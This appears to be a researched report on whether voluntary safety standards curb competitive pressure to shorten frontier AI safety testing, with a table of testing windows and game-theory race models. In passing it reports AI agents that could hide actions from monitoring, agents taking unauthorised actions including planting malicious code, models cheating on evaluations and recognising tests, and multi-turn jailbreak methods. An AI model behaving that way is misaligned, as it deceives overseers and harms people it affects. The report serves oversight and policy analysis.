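# Whether voluntary safety standards reduce competitive pressure to shorten safety testing

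## Safety testing, competition and voluntary standards

Developers and outside parties do safety testing before or around an AI model's release to find out whether the model can cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. Most of the attention goes to frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current capability. These companies compete to release first, and a model that is still in testing brings in no revenue. Voluntary standards are one proposed way to reduce the pressure to shorten testing. They are written rules for building, testing or reporting that no law requires a company to adopt. If all the rivals follow the same rules, none gains much by testing less.

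That argument is plausible but hard to check. A company can publish a commitment and not keep it, or meet its exact terms and still test no longer than it would have anyway.

### What testers do

Part of safety testing measures dangerous capabilities, such as how far a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, places these tests before developers add safeguards, because the aim is to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Some tests are sets of tasks that software can score, while others need people. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another group only web search, ask both to complete steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen, and take the difference in success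 as a sign of the risk that the model adds.

After a developer adds safeguards to a model, red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) try to get round them with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. The developer has to test the safeguards again whenever it trains the model further or connects it to a new tool. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that this testing has become more laborious partly because a model may respond properly to a single request and then supply harmful information after a user has shifted the context over many turns. Tests that use only single prompts miss this fault.

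Testers also study how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, particularly whether it works against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes what Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests, agreed to examine at OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo will check whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard testing can draw it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that such tests have become less reliable because some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour in response.

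Apollo is an outside assessor, an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. Two other outside assessors, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

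### Why the work takes weeks

In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, described three tiers of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* and gave a rough duration for each. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. If those tests raise a concern, staff spend another one to two weeks building attacks by hand and closely reading individual successes and failures. For the most worrying cases, full expert red-teaming and human studies can take several more weeks. A model that needed all three tiers would therefore take a month or longer to test. The institute presented the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

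Evaluators spend much of that time building and repairing tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators who get one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on public benchmarks and existing prompts. With longer access, they can design tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat runs until the results are statistically sound. The comparison holds staffing constant, so part of the gain comes from the additional expert hours.

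Sometimes testers don't have enough time to formally assess a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and only spot-checked, quotes an example from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.) Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

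The testing window is the calendar time between testers getting a model and its release. It is the easiest thing to count but an imperfect measure of how much testing took place. Several outside testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so a day of access is not a full day of work. Much of the testing also happens inside the companies, and the window given to outsiders does not measure it. A short test may also be reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, there is less to investigate. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that release is no longer the barrier that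 matters, since a model can do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, even a long window just before release would start too late to prevent that harm.

### How competition shortens the window

Suppose a developer has a finished model and could run one more week of tests. During that week, the company loses sales and a rival may launch first. The tests may find nothing, and if they do find a problem, much of the benefit goes to people outside the company who would otherwise have been harmed. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, counts this competitive pressure as a separate risk, in which competitors develop and deploy quickly for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems.

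In November 2026, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors seem not to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. However, the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and one day's price is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

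The pressure can also pass from one company to the next. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, which gives other laboratories a market reason to follow when one weakens its standards. Testers' accounts are consistent with this. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a similar report about OpenAI. Outside testers are badly placed to object because companies grant them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on a company's good side.

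### Four kinds of voluntary standard

A process standard specifies the steps a developer takes before release. In frontier AI, it is usually a safety framework, a developer's own policy that lists dangerous capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Such a policy can directly affect testing time by requiring particular tests or a minimum number of days for them.

A shared benchmark is a common set of test tasks on which testers score different developers' models. The startup Gray Swan, for example, measures how often models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers can compare the two models on this measure, but the rates don't measure how long each developer tested its model.

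A disclosure commitment, a promise to publish test results, risks or incidents, determines what outsiders learn. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would expose some hurried releases by requiring developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before deployment. A developer gets full credit only if it gives a rough figure. That figure covers only the time available to consider the results, which is shorter than the whole testing window.

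The remaining kind sets up an institution other than the developer to examine the models or the safety work, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The institution's freedom to publish matters as much as its access. The two assessors gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

Voluntary standards differ in how strongly they are enforced, regardless of what they require. The weakest are pledges that a company can break without anyone noticing or objecting. Stronger standards carry some sanction, meaning any loss a company suffers for breaking them, from exclusion or lost sales to a fine or a refused licence. The strongest serve as a means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts as proof that a company has met a legal requirement. Such a standard can remain voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must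 satisfy the regulator some other way before it may sell the product.

Most safety frameworks are little more than pledges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own definition, and revise their commitments unilaterally. Disclosure commitments are slightly stronger, because readers can notice a missing report. Independent benchmarks are somewhat stronger still, because developers cannot rewrite their scores, although a bad score does not hurt the developer if customers ignore it. Institutions that check developers' work can investigate more deeply than any of these measures allow, but an assessor who enters by invitation cannot stop a release. Government frameworks can be voluntary too, including the White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in August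 in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how legally binding safety testing could work for AI. A regulator would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model, and could demand more tests or stronger safeguards if the results fell short. A developer that skimped on testing to release a model sooner would then risk delaying its release.

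### From a signature to a longer test

The hope that voluntary standards protect testing rests on a chain of causes, each of which needs its own evidence.

| What has to happen | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Rivals adopt the standard | Signatures and published policies from the companies that compete with one another |
| Outsiders can see breaches | Dated testing records, independent audits, lapses that somebody caught |
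| Breaches cost something | Lost contracts, exclusion, fines or refused licences after a lapse |
| Cutting tests pays less | Internal documents or testimony that a company held a launch because of the standard |
| Testing becomes longer or deeper | Testing windows, staff hours and methods before and after adoption, set against companies that did not adopt |

Adoption is the best-documented aspect of voluntary safety standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, that four more joined later, and that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. But a signature is evidence only of adoption. It doesn't distinguish companies that always meant to test thoroughly from companies that mean to test less than they promised, because neither loses anything by signing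 if nobody can detect the shortfall.

Outsiders probably could not tell if a developer broke a voluntary safety standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on promises made in 2023. Almost all earned the point for working with industry peers and standards bodies, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, which would have let outsiders spot a lapse.

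*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that better testing methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, those incidents happened less because developers lacked knowledge than because they lacked a reason to act on it.

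Standards might still help without sanctions. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies and evaluators who follow a common protocol spend less time negotiating the terms of access, which could allow more testing in the same period.

### The missing comparison

Even a clear record of longer tests would leave the cause uncertain, because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without the standard. For example, Anthropic delayed the release of advanced AI models in November 2026, shortly after signing an agreement with President Trump to police its own models. The agreement alone is a poor explanation for the delay, because Amodei's essay announcing the delay went further than the agreement did, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

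The delay also had other causes. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that a model had broken into another organisation's systems. Amodei denied that any specific incident prompted the decision, so the remaining possible causes are general alarm, public pressure and his own convictions. The delay also postponed the start of training, which does not in itself lengthen safety testing.

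Comparing signatories with other companies has a different problem, because companies choose whether to sign. In the study of the White House promises, companies with high scores tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum. Signing and membership may have improved their conduct, or the more careful companies may have joined first.

Comparing testing times before and after adoption can also understate a standard's effect. If competition is shortening testing across the industry, a standard that keeps testing times steady has worked, even though the comparison would show no change.

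A standard's effect is easier to separate from other influences when the standard specifies a number. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. If evaluation periods had begun to cluster around 20 business days soon afterwards, the code would be the most likely cause. But Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. This is only one model, and the code's figure doesn't apply to every evaluation.

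## How long developers have tested models before release, 2023 to 2026

The most widely quoted figures on testing time come from a Financial Times report of April 2025. OpenAI allowed six months to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but gave testers of its new model o3 only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some of them said the change came from OpenAI's desire to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

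Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* puts the testing period for GPT-4 at up to six months. It also cites a person who knew about the tests and said that dangerous capabilities came to light two months in. A one-week test at that pace would have missed them. However, GPT-4's testers probably had to work out methods that later testers could reuse, so the same work may have taken less than two months in 2025.

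### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI had already compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week in spring 2024, The Washington Post reported. Three anonymous people said that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. This evidence is firmer than the evidence for o3 because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed that the tests took a single week. The representative said that a week was enough to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

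Much of the preparation took place before that week. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch date. It also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. In April, company leaders agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it easier to act on a bad result, because OpenAI would have had to release a weaker model but not delay the launch.

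The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reads the risk scores and recommends changes, that the rushed schedule would leave limited time to analyse the results. Outsiders could not see the results until OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, about three months after the launch.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had not cut corners and had committed to allocating more time in future. If the Financial Times' sources were right about o3, OpenAI broke that commitment within a year.

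### What outside testers got

Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's system cards. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, according to a footnote in the same paper.

METR received GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025, along with some technical information and some of OpenAI's own benchmark results, and ran what it called a preliminary set of evaluations. In November 2025, METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. In February 2026, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was giving outside testers "only days", and had earlier made similar complaints about OpenAI.

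Government institutes have published less about their testing windows. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the American standards agency NIST, says only that the US and UK institutes had access for a "limited period" in 2024. The UK institute published findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute may have had the model before the announcement, so those six days can't be treated as the testing window. Anthropic also did not make the model public, so there was no ordinary release date to finish testing by.

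In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to unnamed people cited in a Financial Times report. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays their account. Anthropic may have had a reason other than commercial haste. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, the previous model. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. Whatever the reason, the institute had no time to test the new model and report findings that could change its safeguards before launch.

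For other recent models, outsiders know that testing happened but not how long it took. OpenAI says it used evaluations of GPT-5 by METR, SecureBio (which tests biological risks) and others, but gives no dates. METR (2026) details the access OpenAI gave METR to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but not the dates of that access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists when METR published its evaluations, up to Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, but not when it had access to the models.

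| Model | Release | Who tested | Testing window | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers for OpenAI | Up to six months | Anonymous people in the press, via Windows Central |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI staff and hired evaluators | One week | Anonymous people and an OpenAI representative, via Sun Journal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | US and UK government institutes | "Limited period" | Government summary by NIST |
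| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week | Assessor's post by METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days | Anonymous people in the press, via The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | System card, via Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, SecureBio and others | Not stated | Developer's post by OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK institute | One week or less | System card, via Charnock and colleagues |
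| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | About two weeks | Assessor's dated log by METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Outside testers | Days | Commentary by thezvi |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026, not public | UK institute | Not stated | Press report by The Star |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Assessor's report by METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026, restricted | UK institute | None before release | Anonymous people in the press, via Ticong |
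| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | Not stated | Assessor's list of reports by METR |

The large drop in testing time came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. After that, the stated testing periods stay close to a week, with no clear downward trend. The longest is METR's two weeks in late 2025. The record also becomes less complete over time, and three of the five entries for 2026 give no length.

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The week listed for GPT-4o covers OpenAI's own evaluations, while the weeks listed for the two Claude Sonnet models cover only testing done by outsiders.

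### Which version they tested

Developers often give testers a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. This lets testing start earlier and makes the testing window look longer, but the results may not apply to the model customers eventually use. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that a former OpenAI technical employee called the practice bad. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, and OpenAI also gave early checkpoints to the outside testers of GPT-5.

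According to its dated log, METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published the report on 19 November. Except where METR refers to the early checkpoint, its results date from after the bug warning. METR therefore had at most one week of the two-week window to make the measurements it relied on, and only two days before the first draft.

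METR still used the earlier days to examine failed runs for broken tasks and to send OpenAI a list of questions about the model's training. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on 10 November.

A longer testing window can widen the gap between the version tested and the version released. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over the EU code's 20 business days. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model while outsiders test it, but must then either delay the release or give up a month of improvements. It can also have outsiders test an early version at length and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no doubt about which version was tested, but the length of the test is unknown.

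### More testing per day

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it needed less time because automated tests had made its process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible because software can run thousands of tests at once and overnight. A week in 2025 could therefore contain more testing than a month in 2023.

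The number of tests matters most for rare faults. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the example of a model that inserts a security hole about once in every million requests for code. If testers make n independent requests, their chance of getting at least one such hole is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. With 100,000 requests, the chance is about 10%. It takes about three million requests to reach 95%. No team could make that many requests and read the responses by hand, so automation is the only realistic way to look for such a fault, and it works only if the software can detect the hole.

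People still have to interpret test results. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on another AI model searched 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff reviewed those 27 by hand and confirmed cheating in 14. METR's main result is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Counting the 14 runs as failures reduced the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

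Cheating also made the result for GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither figure robust. Running the tasks faster would not have helped, because the difficulty was deciding how to count the cheating.

When one model judges another in a developer's automated tests, additional runs will miss the same faults if both models have the same blind spots. In thezvi's reading, most of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 increasingly remarked during training that it was being tested, so more tests of a kind it recognises would add little.

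The length of a testing period doesn't show whether a developer left out a test. Some of the most informative tests are hard to automate. To find out how far a model could help with biological weapons, testers may fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) and bring in outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to the Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, mentioned a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI responded that no standard requires these tests and that it documents its methods openly.

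Testing has also become more work. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that all the models the UK institute had tested by December 2025 were still vulnerable to attacks on their safeguards, but that breaking in took its testers 40 times longer than two years before. Because safeguards are stronger, red-teamers can try far less in the same amount of time. Computing power also limits testing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's July 2026 warning that cheaper evaluations may underestimate what models can do. Automation can shorten testing but make it more expensive.

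OpenAI could check its claim by running its current automated tests on the early version of GPT-4 to see whether they find within days the capabilities that took testers two months to find. It could also plant known faults in a model and compare how many its faster and slower testing processes catch. METR did something similar on a small scale when it tried its monitor for detecting cheating on examples it had already identified, and the monitor caught 95% of them.

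Developers could publish the number of test runs, the computing power and the expert hours they spent on each model. If all three rose while testing time shrank, the argument that automation explains the shorter tests would look strong. The Financial Times' sources instead described fewer resources as well as less time. OpenAI's replies, as reported by The Decoder and Windows Central, contain no figures that would settle the matter.

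### How often new models arrive

The pace of releases gives a rough idea of the competitive pressure. OpenAI released at least four models between February and November 2025: GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. thezvi estimates that by early 2026 even Anthropic was releasing models only a month or two apart.

At Anthropic's pace of releases, one more week of testing would take up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time between models. Twenty business days would take up about half of that time, or nearly all of it when releases are a month apart. A testing period as long as GPT-4's would span three to six releases. Testers may also have to start on the next model soon after finishing the previous one.

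These gaps don't show how much a company would lose by delaying a release. A company can test one model while it trains the next, and customers don't switch providers with every release. Frequent releases also don't prove that any company tested less because of them.

### Testing time after the commitments

The evidence that testing periods have shrunk is weaker than it looks from the number of news articles. The Decoder, Windows Central and City AM all repeat one Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate it. The report's anonymous sources were well placed to know how long testers had, but nobody outside OpenAI can check their figures or tell whether they chose the worst examples. The one-week figure for GPT-4o is much more reliable because OpenAI confirmed it.

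Assessors' reports have a different weakness, because the developer may have to approve what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It also warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

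No common rule requires developers or assessors to report when testing started and ended, and the length of testing is still open to negotiation for each evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a September proposal for assessors who work inside a developer, lists duration among seven design questions for the assessor and developer to settle before an evaluation begins. METR's list of evaluations goes back only to March 2023, and the record contains only one long testing period, GPT-4's six months, which is too little to tell whether that length was ever normal.

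Subject to those limits, OpenAI's testing windows seem to have shrunk after it made voluntary commitments to the White House in the summer of 2023, between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This does not show that the commitments failed, because a company can keep a promise to test whether it tests for one week or six months. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had complied by conducting "extensive internal and external" tests of GPT-4o. Competition also grew over the same period, and without the commitments OpenAI might have tested even less or given fewer outside testers access.

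Some evidence suggests that outside testing became more common while testing windows stayed short. METR lists one evaluation in partnership with developers in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025. METR also began to publish its results sooner. Its evaluation of GPT-4o came out about three months after the launch, but its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on the days OpenAI released those models. The commitments may have encouraged these changes, though METR's own growth and the faster pace of releases would have increased the number of evaluations anyway.

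## Why rivals cut testing, and what a shared standard could change

OpenAI's testing windows shrank while competition grew, but that doesn't prove competition was the cause. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when competition alone would be enough to shorten testing. Under some conditions, two developers both cut their tests even though both would do better if neither did. Game theory also gives a rough estimate of how strong a standard must be to prevent this.

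### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race between two developers, who must each complete W steps of work. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which represents market dominance, and they split it if they finish together. In each round, each developer either plays safe, which means paying for safety precautions and completing one step, or plays unsafe, which means skipping them and completing s steps, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, skipping the precautions in every round shortens the project by a third.

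A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of suffering a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe in only half of the rounds, the probability is p/2.

Both developers also earn some income each round from products they release. In a short race, the prize divided by the number of rounds is far larger than this income. The income and the cost of precautions then hardly affect either developer's choice, which depends almost entirely on the prize and the risk of disaster.

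In the model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a safe developer takes W rounds to win and an unsafe one takes only W/s, so the unsafe developer's winnings per round are s times as large. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round as a multiple of B/W.

| This developer | Its rival | Payoff | With s = 1.5 and p = 0.5 |
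|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | s(1 − p) | 0.75 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | s(1 − p)/2 | 0.375 |

With the numbers in the last column, a developer earns more by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. It earns 0.75 instead of 0.50 against a safe rival, and 0.375 instead of nothing against an unsafe one. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers play unsafe and earn 0.375 each, although they would earn 0.50 each if both played safe.

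### When cutting tests hurts both developers

Two developers that both play safe earn more than two that both play unsafe when 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s. The faster unsafe play is, the riskier it has to be before the two would earn more by both playing safe.

Whether they do avoid it is a separate matter. Han and colleagues imagine a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe play is more likely to displace unsafe play than the reverse if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up the payoffs in the table, that happens when:

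1/2 + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2

This simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s), which is a much higher bar.

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, both developers play unsafe and earn more by doing so. Above 78%, the danger to themselves makes them play safe. Between the thresholds, both cut their tests, although both would earn more if neither did. The paper gives the same thresholds, and its simulations of 100 developers are consistent with them, with unsafe play dominating at a risk of 60% and safe play at 90%.

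The problem remains even if skipping precautions makes a developer only 10% faster. Even a narrow lead wins the whole prize, so the range in which both lose is wider than before, with thresholds of 9% and 70%. More competitors also make the problem worse. With five developers and s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them skips precautions and wins.

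Han and colleagues also tried two milder deterrents. The first was retaliation, which they modelled by adding developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, much as a company does when its safety policy lets it lower its standards after a rival does. In a short race, this changed neither threshold, because an unsafe developer's lead from the first round is enough to win. The second was the risk of exposure, where a developer found to be playing unsafe loses its product income for that round. This didn't change the thresholds either, even when the loss continued in later rounds.

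In the model, a disclosure commitment barely changes how much a developer tests if publishing a lapse reduces the developer's sales but leaves it free to win the market.

### How large a sanction would have to be

Suppose a standard came with a sanction that took a share f of an unsafe developer's winnings. This extension is an illustration built on the payoffs above, and Han and colleagues did not test it. Both unsafe payoffs shrink by a factor of 1 − f, so safe play wins out when:

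1/2 > (1 − f) × 3s(1 − p)/2, or f > 1 − 1/(3s(1 − p))

With s = 1.5 and a 50% risk of disaster (p = 0.5), f has to exceed about 56%, so the developer would have to expect to lose more than half of what it won by cutting its tests. This threshold falls from 63% at a 40% risk to 26% at a 70% risk, because a greater risk of disaster itself discourages cutting tests. With five developers instead of two, the sanction needed at a 50% risk is about 88%.

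These are expected losses, so they also depend on the chance of detection. If outsiders catch 60% of the developers that cut their tests, the sanction has to take about 93% of the winnings of each one caught. If they catch fewer than 56%, even taking all of the winnings is not enough.

The calculation assumes that a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A developer that expects its rival to test properly needs less deterrence, as the next table shows for s = 1.5 and p = 0.5.

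| Chance that the rival plays safe | Share of winnings the sanction must take |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 33% |

A shared standard could therefore help in two ways. It could penalize developers for cutting tests, and it could give each developer better reason to believe that the other is testing. Dated test records or outside audits might provide that reassurance without any fine. At a risk of 50%, however, reassurance alone is not enough, because a developer that is certain its rival will test still gains by cutting its own tests. Reassurance would be enough only if the risk, p, exceeded 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67% here. Between 67% and 78%, the two developers cut tests only because each fears that the other will.

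### What the model assumes

Nobody has measured p or s for a real AI release, so the percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model also treats testing as all or nothing, while real developers choose between, say, one week and three. It assumes the winner takes the whole prize, but in practice a developer that releases second can still sell its AI model.

The lower threshold depends on measuring earnings per round, which favors collecting the prize sooner. If developers cared only about total earnings, two safe developers would each earn B/2 and two unsafe ones would each earn (1 − p)B/2. With any risk, both would then be better off if both were safe, but they would still cut tests at risks between 0% and 67%, whatever the speed advantage. Per-round earnings make more sense if a developer that finishes early can start on the next race.

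A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues measure "social welfare" by averaging the developers' payoffs. In an extension, a disaster also hurts the rival developer, but this doesn't change the thresholds for a short race. They therefore call the area below 33% an "innovation zone", where unsafe play is best for all the developers. If a disaster would kill people outside the industry, a risk of 1% might be far too high.

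Between the two thresholds, a voluntary standard can work because each developer wants the other to be bound and might accept being bound in return. Below 33%, neither wants the standard, since both profit from skipping the tests while outsiders bear part of the risk. The real risk from any one release is probably a few per cent or less, so the range below 33% may be the more important one.

The length of the race also matters. In a long race, product income outweighs the distant prize, and the prospect of losing that income after exposure deters unsafe play. With the paper's values and no chance of exposure, developers that copy their rival's last move hold out against unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%, although both would earn more by playing unsafe until it reaches 50%. Between those levels, risk-taking should be encouraged by the model's measure, which again leaves out harm to the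 public. AI companies resemble developers in both short and long races, since they earn income from every release and also hope for a much larger prize.

Cimpeanu and colleagues drop the assumption that every developer competes equally with every other. In their simulations, unsafe play became markedly less common when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. It changed little in networks where every developer had the same number of rivals. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on the few developers with many rivals and let their behaviour spread. However, the simulated populations had at least 100 members, and only a handful of companies compete at the frontier of AI. Most of those companies already compete with one another, so there may be no wider population to influence.

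### Commitments that companies choose to make

The 2019 model has no agreements. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds them. Before the race, each developer can offer to play safe, and the commitment takes effect only if both offer. A developer that breaks the commitment loses speed as a punishment. Developers that never committed can play unsafe without punishment.

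Either a rival or an outside institution can punish an unsafe developer. A rival that does so also slows itself down. In the main example, the punishment cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, making it slower than a developer that follows every precaution. The rival loses 0.3 of its own speed in one version of the example and 1 in the other.

The outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

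- When the risk is low, most developers decline to commit and play unsafe.
- In the lower part of the range where both lose by cutting tests, most developers commit, play safe and punish those who cheat.
- When the risk is higher, most developers play safe without committing at all.

The commitment makes a difference in the middle case partly because signatories play safe only with rivals that have also committed, and play unsafe against those that haven't. A developer therefore can't gain by refusing to sign and then overtaking a rival that is bound to play safe. A company that publishes a safety policy on its own lacks this protection, because its promise binds it whatever its rivals do.

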